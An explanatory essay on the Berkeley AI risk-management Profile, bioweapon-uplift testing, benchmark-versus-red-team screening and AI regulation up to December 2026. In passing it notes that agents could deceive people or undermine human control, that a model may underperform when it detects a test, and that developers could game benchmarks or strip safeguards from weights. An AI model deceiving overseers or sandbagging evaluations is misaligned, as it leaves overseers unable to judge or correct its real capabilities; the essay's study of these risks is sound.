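The company that trains a model handles the tests that require access to the model or its training data. It also identifies foreseeable misuses, takes precautions against them and gives other companies the information they need. A company that builds a medical chatbot on the model assesses the risks of medical use, asks for missing information and reports serious flaws to the model's developer. If it also retrains the model on its own data, it should consider the guidance for model developers, because retraining can give the model new abilities.

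Either condition alone makes a company responsible, so two companies can be responsible for the same task. This is safer than assigning each task only to the best-placed company, because each could then claim that the other was better placed. But nobody has the job of settling disputes, and a small company may not know what its supplier has left untested.

Barrett and colleagues suggest three lines of defence within a single company. The research team manages the risks of its own work and reports to the chief executive, while a separate risk team and the internal auditors each report to the board.

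### The high-priority steps

The Profile has guidance for dozens of NIST subcategories, but Barrett and colleagues single out nine steps as the minimum for anyone using it. They are, shortened and partly reworded:

1. Check or update the other steps when making go/no-go decisions, especially before major stages of development or deployment (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the tasks that your organisation is equipped to do (Govern 2.1).
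3. Set thresholds for risk tolerance "to prevent unacceptable risks" (Map 1.5).
4. List the ways that people could foreseeably use, misuse or abuse the model, and the likely impacts (Map 1.1).
5. Identify whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic impacts (Map 5.1).
6. Use red teams and adversarial testing to find dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and other emergent properties (Measure 1.1).
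7. Track important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured" (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Implement controls that reduce risk throughout the model's life (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
9. Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organisation (Govern 4.2).

A risk-tolerance threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, above which a developer should not proceed. It can be a number, a description or both. Barrett and colleagues want thresholds to rule out any "substantial probability" of severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer has not adequately mitigated. They also suggest leaving a margin of safety, as in other kinds of engineering, between the threshold and the worst failure that testers consider plausible.

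To judge severity, a developer looks for factors such as a model's ability to deceive people, its usefulness for making weapons, or goals that differ from what its designers intended. More factors usually mean a larger potential impact, but the Profile has no scoring system for combining them. After rating severity, the developer can consider estimating harm in deaths or years of healthy life lost. Such quantitative estimates were central to Barrett's nuclear work, but they are optional in the Profile.

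In red teaming, experts try to draw harmful behaviour or capabilities out of a model. Red teams should examine the model both before and after its final stage of training, which can introduce new problems. Independent testers should take part, and they need enough time and access, because a shallow test can give false assurance. A separate paper by Barrett and colleagues covers how to combine red teams with cheaper automated tests.

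One of the profile's specific limits is that developers should increase the computing power used for training in small steps, for example by no more than tripling it at a time, and test the model after each step. At that rate, a company that wants to use 100 times as much computing power needs at least five steps, so it tests four intermediate models before the final one. If a dangerous ability emerges gradually, the company has a chance to notice it early. The drawback is that the company must pay to train and test models it may never sell.

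Developers who intend to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, should first offer the model through an interface they control. They should publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period and they are confident they have managed the risks. This order matters because they cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

### An invented case: help with biological weapons

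Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Because it trained the model, the developer takes responsibility for the assessment under Govern 2.1. The figures below are invented, and the developer could reasonably choose a different measure.

| Step | What the developer records | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable misuse (Map 1.1) | Someone could use the model to help make a biological weapon | Bring in biologists and national security specialists |
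| Severity (Map 5.1) | An attack could kill very many people, and the harm would be irreversible | Rate the impact as catastrophic and keep the risk a priority even if an attack seems unlikely |
| Threshold (Map 1.5) | The model must not raise a novice's success rate on a safe stand-in task by more than 10 percentage points over web search | Add a 3-point margin, so the worst plausible increase must be 7 points or less |
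| Red teaming (Measure 1.1) | Novices succeed 10 percent of the time with web search and 17 percent with the model. Better prompts might raise the increase from 7 points to 12 | Treat 12 points as the worst plausible increase |
| First go/no-go decision (Manage 1.1) | 12 is above the limit of 7 | Do not release |
| Controls (Manage 1.3 and 2.4) | With refusal training and filters, the measured increase is 2 points and the worst plausible increase is 5. Testers with access to the weights can remove the safeguards, which brings it back to 12 | Consider release through a controlled interface, but keep the weights private |
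| Unmeasured risk (Measure 3.2) | Nobody has tested how much the model helps trained biologists | Put the risk in a register and list events that would trigger a new assessment |
| Second go/no-go decision (Manage 1.1) | 5 is below the limit of 7, but the risk from trained biologists has no figure | Start a limited release and monitor for misuse |
| Reporting (Govern 4.2) | The danger found, the safeguards and the remaining uncertainty | Publish a summary and give sensitive details only to auditors and others who need them |

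The first decision depends on comparing the limit with the worst plausible increase rather than the measured one. The measured increase of 7 points would have passed even with the margin, so a developer using only the test result would have released the model without the extra safeguards.

The choice of threshold matters just as much. If the developer had set it at 15 points with the same margin, the limit would have been 12, and the original model would have passed with every step still completed. Barrett and colleagues try to prevent this by asking developers to consider what society regards as unacceptable, as well as their own tolerance. But they do not give a number, and "substantial probability" is open to interpretation, so two companies could both follow the Profile while accepting very different risks.

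The Profile tells developers not to ignore a risk just because it is hard to measure, but recording the risk in a register doesn't settle whether to release the model. A cautious developer could adopt a qualitative threshold, such as no release until someone has tested the model with trained biologists, while a less cautious one could record the same uncertainty and release the model anyway.

### Testing the guidance on released models

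Barrett, Newman and colleagues tested how the guidance might work in practice by applying it to four released models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 (*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, 2023). For each model, they rated how far its developer had fulfilled each high-priority step as high, medium or low, or as unclear where they found too little information. For version 1.1, they published a separate test document covering newer models.

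Barrett and colleagues point out two limits. They used only public information, and they applied the guidance after release, whereas a developer would use it while building the model.

The ratings are hard to interpret because they rely on public information. A company may run careful tests without publishing them, or fail to follow a good policy it has published. A high rating could therefore partly reflect openness, and an unclear rating does not show that a company skipped a step. In an example from the Profile, xAI offered Grok-1 in stages before publishing its weights, as the guidance recommends, but Barrett and colleagues did not know what safety tests the company had run in between.

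The test is also somewhat circular, because Barrett and colleagues drew part of the guidance from what leading developers, including OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, were already doing. For instance, OpenAI had listed possible misuses of GPT-2 in 2019, and that list apparently shaped its later rules for GPT-3. When one of these developers rates well on a step drawn from such practices, the rating partly reflects the step's origin. Barrett and colleagues also rated the models against their own guidance, and independent raters might have read the same documents differently.

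For these reasons, the test is better evidence that outsiders can apply the steps to real models than that the steps reduce risk. It also doesn't show that developers adopted the Profile, because all four models came out before version 1.0. Companies that develop large models did comment on drafts, but that doesn't show that they used the finished guidance to decide whether to release a model.

### Other standards and the move to AI agents

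In July 2024, NIST published its own Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which applies the same framework to AI that produces text, images and other content. Barrett noted in October 2023 that NIST planned to focus on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and the origin of content, such as whether a person or an AI made an image. The Berkeley group focused more on the companies that train the underlying models and on severe harm.

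The Berkeley group meant its profile to complement and inform NIST's separate one, but the documented borrowing went the other way. Barrett and colleagues added many of NIST's recommended actions to version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile, including a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk and protection for whistleblowers. In AI 600-1, NIST also changed its earlier warning about unacceptable risks, replacing cases where catastrophic risks are present with cases where "large-scale risks could occur." Read literally, the new wording covers more situations, because a risk only has to be possible and need not be catastrophic, but it still doesn't include a numerical threshold for developers.

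Companies can also use the Profile with ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk. In a separate document, Barrett and colleagues match their guidance to clauses of that standard and of the EU AI Act. Companies can therefore avoid running a separate process for each, but using the Profile does not by itself prove that they comply with either. In ISO's risk standards, "risk" can include the chance of a better outcome than expected, while Barrett and his co-authors generally use the word only for possible harm.

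In Version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues warned that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision, could learn to deceive people or undermine human control. They advised great caution in building agents, but judged the technology too new for much practical guidance and left the subject to a future version. At the time, Anthropic still described its model's ability to operate a computer as experimental.

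Berkeley colleagues addressed the subject about a year later in a separate document, the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. According to Bay Area Science's notice for the launch event, *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, agents share many risks with other advanced AI but pose new challenges because they operate independently. The 67-page profile came out in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Its listed authors are Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman, Krystal Jackson, Evan R. Murphy and Charlotte Yuan. Barrett is not among them, though all except Yuan had worked with him on version 1.1.

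## Capability testing and the legal force of standards

The Berkeley Profile recommends that developers use red teams, but expert testing is too slow and expensive to repeat every time a model changes. In *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024), Barrett and colleagues suggest using cheap tests to decide which models need expert testing. The paper focuses on dual-use capabilities, which serve legitimate work but could also help someone carry out an attack.

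### Cheap tests and expert tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A computer can grade a model on it quickly, and anyone can repeat the test if the questions are public. But a public benchmark on weapons has to leave out the details an attacker would most want, so it measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. For example, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) notes that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used multiple-choice test, had sensitive information removed before its release.

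In closed red teaming, specialists question the model in private. They can ask about sensitive details, which makes their judgment more accurate, but this method costs much more.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a group with enough money and access test many models with both benchmarks and red-teaming and measure how closely the scores correlate. They expect a substantial correlation. If they are right, developers can run benchmarks often during development and reserve red-teaming for models that score high on them.

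### Where to set the cut-off

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 models need screening and ten of them are dangerous. The benchmark costs $1,000 per model. A red-team evaluation costs $200,000 per model and would recognise every dangerous one. Red-teaming all 100 would cost $20 million. The alternative is to run the benchmark on all of them for $100,000 and red-team only those that reach a cut-off score, which could save money but miss dangerous models that score below it.

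| Cut-off score | Models sent to the red team | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 | $8.1 million | $11.9 million |
| 70 | 20 | 9 | 1 | $4.1 million | $15.9 million |
| 80 | 10 | 6 | 4 | $2.1 million | $17.9 million |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 costs another $4 million and finds one more dangerous model, which is cheap if that model could help someone start a pandemic. Raising the cut-off to 80 instead saves $2 million but misses three more dangerous models.

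A developer would not have this table in advance. To learn that a cut-off of 70 misses a dangerous model, someone has to red-team models that score below 70. Red-teaming a random 20 of those 80 models would cost $4 million and have only a 25% chance of finding the missed one. This is a good reason to put many models through both tests before relying on the cheap one.

A high correlation also provides limited reassurance. Suppose four weak models score 20 or 30 on the benchmark and 0 or 20 with the red team, while four strong models score 80 or 90 on the benchmark and 50 or 70 with the red team. Each group includes every combination of its scores. The correlation across all eight models is 0.92, but among the four strong models it is zero. The benchmark separates weak models from strong ones but doesn't help to choose among the strong ones, where the danger is.

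### Leaked questions

Barrett and colleagues warn that developers could game a public benchmark by putting a version of its questions into the training data. Training on correct answers raises the score, which could send a harmless model to the red team and waste money. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse or fail those questions, a dangerous model could score below the cut-off. WMDP is open to this misuse because researchers also use it to develop ways of making models forget hazardous knowledge. A developer could remove the knowledge the questions cover and leave related knowledge in place.

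Leaks can also happen by accident. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. An AI company could easily collect the same pages as training data.

Private questions reduce the problem because a model can't have memorised unpublished results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory OpenAI test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. Outsiders can't repeat the test, however, and 21 results is a small sample.

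### Do public benchmarks still separate models?

The scheme saves money only if some models score below the cut-off. On the biology questions in WMDP, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86.4 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3 for gpt-oss-120b, 83.2 for Qwen3-Coder and 78.1 for Code World Model, each plus or minus about two points. Code World Model is still clearly the weakest of the four, but the top two scores are too close to rank. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), most of the models tested exceeded the threshold for hazardous biological knowledge.

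In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reviewed the biology tests that companies use. They judged one set of long-form questions saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. Scores have more room to rise on harder tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. The best models score about 52 percent on it, and human experts about 22 percent.

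That leaves room for improvement, but it makes the cut-off hard to choose. Every model with a virology score listed by Anterola and colleagues beats the expert average, including GPT-4o from 2024, which scored about 30 percent. A cut-off at expert level would therefore send all of them to the red team and save no money. A higher cut-off would save money, but the developer would have to explain why a model that outscores virologists doesn't need expert testing.

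### Do benchmark scores predict real help?

Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve in writing or on a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four benchmarks they beat experts who worked without AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests the novices did not know how to get the best answers from them.

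A laboratory trial gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main test was whether they could complete a series of tasks that models how scientists produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). People with AI tended to get further through the steps. A pooled estimate across tasks put their success rate at 1.4 times that of the others, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI lowering the success rate somewhat or more than doubling it.

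RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and that such advice had become more accurate by 2026. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore only part of the reason the novices failed, and a repeat with current models could come out differently.

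These trials show that a high benchmark score can overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. That finding is compatible with Barrett and colleagues' scheme, which needs benchmarks only to rank models in roughly the right order. The limited evidence on whether benchmarks do this is mixed. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. The models' scores on a virology test also rose, from about 35 to 38 percent. Opus 4.6 then reached about 42 percent, yet evaluators judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that these trials were small, and that a model may underperform when it detects a test.

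The order may also depend on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, who mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, from organised groups, which can combine that information with skills and equipment they already have. A benchmark that predicts how much a model helps novices may not reliably predict how much it helps experts.

### Problems with the expert tests

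The proposal treats red teaming as the more accurate measure, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises usually end once the model produces something harmful. Red teams rarely check whether a person could use that output, or could have found it with a web search. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer controlled trials that measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than with existing tools.

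Trials can also provide weak evidence. Before releasing Beam, its developers compared how much Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan work on one dangerous virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the results were not statistically significant and may not apply to other biological threats.

Noisy expert scores make any correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, and real differences between models account for 90 percent of the variation in benchmark scores but only half of the variation in red-team scores. Researchers would then measure a correlation of 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.6, and could wrongly conclude that the benchmark is a poor guide.

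Vaccaro and colleagues propose a scheme much like Barrett's. They would use past trials to estimate how benchmark scores translate into uplift, then run new trials only as spot checks or when a new model's predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. The spot checks are a useful addition because they give a developer some chance of finding a dangerous model that the benchmark missed. Vaccaro and colleagues have not yet fitted their formula to data, and they find existing trials too small and inconsistent to compare.

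Of the two steps in *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, red teaming now matters more for the newest and strongest models at the leading companies, and benchmarks contribute little. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* finds that Anthropic's judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel chemical or biological weapons rests mostly on human red teaming. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same release, says this is because the models keep saturating the formal tests. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make such weapons. Benchmarks remain useful for checking a model during training and for screening the many smaller models that nobody will pay experts to examine.

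### The case for mandatory standards

A company can run these tests, get bad results and still release the model unless a law prevents it. Brandie Nonnecke, Barrett and Jessica Newman addressed this problem in a 2023 policy brief for American and European policymakers. CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards* summarises its three recommendations: developers of advanced AI should have to follow appropriate risk-management standards, their models should undergo sufficient evaluation before release, and regulators should provide oversight and penalties.

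In their Tech Policy Press article that December, Barrett and colleagues put more weight on writing the standards. They asked for evaluation procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk, then for a legal duty to follow them and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce that duty. They wrote that the leadership crisis at OpenAI the month before showed how fragile voluntary commitments are when they depend on executives. They also said their own Profile was not enough by itself. The rules they asked for would govern how companies develop AI, and are much narrower than the worldwide ban that Barrett and Baum had weighed in 2017.

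In the October 2023 slides, which carry the note "All views here are my own", Barrett distinguishes two ways such rules develop. In top-down regulation, a legislature creates the authority first and leaves many details for later, as the EU did with its AI Act. In bottom-up regulation, experts first write practices that companies can use, as NIST did with its framework. Standards connect the two, since they supply the technical detail for laws and can bring voluntary practices into law.

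On this view, voluntary guidance prepares for regulation, with the advantage of being quick to change. Barrett lists the obstacles to setting firm rules early: best practices are still new, and some standards must wait for better methods, such as ways to explain how a model reaches its answers.

### Voluntary or binding?

Flexibility also lets companies weaken their commitments. According to a METR count cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine of twelve published company policies set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. The thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them. Anthropic once listed cyberattacks in its policy as a possible danger and put off setting a threshold for them. In February 2026 it dropped the category without having set one.

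In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding standards set by the government. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes putting the burden of proof on developers. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe, and a developer would have to show that its model keeps the risk below that limit. The paper's illustrative limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The idea is borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, where designers must show that a reactor core is expected to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Evan Murphy, who worked on the Berkeley Profile, is a co-author, but Barrett is not.

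Such a low probability is very hard to demonstrate by testing. Even if every trial were independent and none failed, a developer would need about 300,000 trials to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence. Reactor designers can combine the known failure rates of parts in a fault tree, but Anterola and colleagues note that comparable data don't exist for biological risk because sophisticated modern attacks have almost never happened. Wasil and colleagues would also accept evidence about a model's internal workings, its training and the company's safety culture, but a regulator would still have to decide whether all the evidence together demonstrates a probability as low as 1 in 100,000.

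If nobody can supply the proof, the outcome depends on who is required to supply it. A company may release a model whose danger is unknown under voluntary guidance, but not under affirmative safety.

Advocates of lighter rules have a reasonable point about timing. CERRE (2023), a European think tank on regulation, asked for "tiered, yet limited regulatory obligations" aimed at high-risk uses. The testing evidence partly supports this caution. Anterola and colleagues could not derive a defensible limit for biological risk because no existing test is at once unsaturated, widely validated and able to cover every stage of an attack. If a legislature had written a WMDP cut-off into law in 2024, most capable models would now exceed it, whether or not they were dangerous.

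Cost is also a concern. At full attendance, the trial by Hong and colleagues would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. A large developer could pay for that before a major release, but a small one might not be able to.

Neither point is a strong argument against binding rules as such. A law can exempt small developers and require other companies to test, report and admit inspectors, while a regulator updates the tests and limits. This is close to how Barrett combines law and standards, but it works only if someone other than the companies decides how strict the standards are.

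### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine those who don't comply from August 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply.

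California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state rules for three years. In July, they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for audits, incident reports and uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September,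 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

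| Request by Barrett's group | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | Federal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for unacceptable risk | Companies that sign the Code set and justify their own | Developers set their own capability thresholds | SAFE: the government sets safety standards. FRONTIER: no binding federal standards |
| Mandatory standards | The Act's duties are binding, but signing the Code is optional | Developers must explain how they use recognised standards, and must follow their own framework | SAFE: models must meet the government's standards |
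| Evaluation before release | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing | Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments | SAFE: government evaluators test models. MONITOR and FRONTIER: independent organisations do |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The regulator could block a release. MONITOR: every advanced model needs approval |

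Europe and California require developers to manage risk but leave them much of the choice about how much risk to accept. The voluntary Profile has the same weakness, though a company that breaks its own published rules in California now faces a penalty.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the 2023 requests. Many others, including Wasil and colleagues and the groups behind the ARI letter, have called for similar measures, so the resemblance is not evidence that Barrett's group influenced the act.

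The White House has meanwhile acted without a new statute. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A later administration could drop such a policy more easily than it could repeal a law, but legislation would be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not apply until mid-2028.
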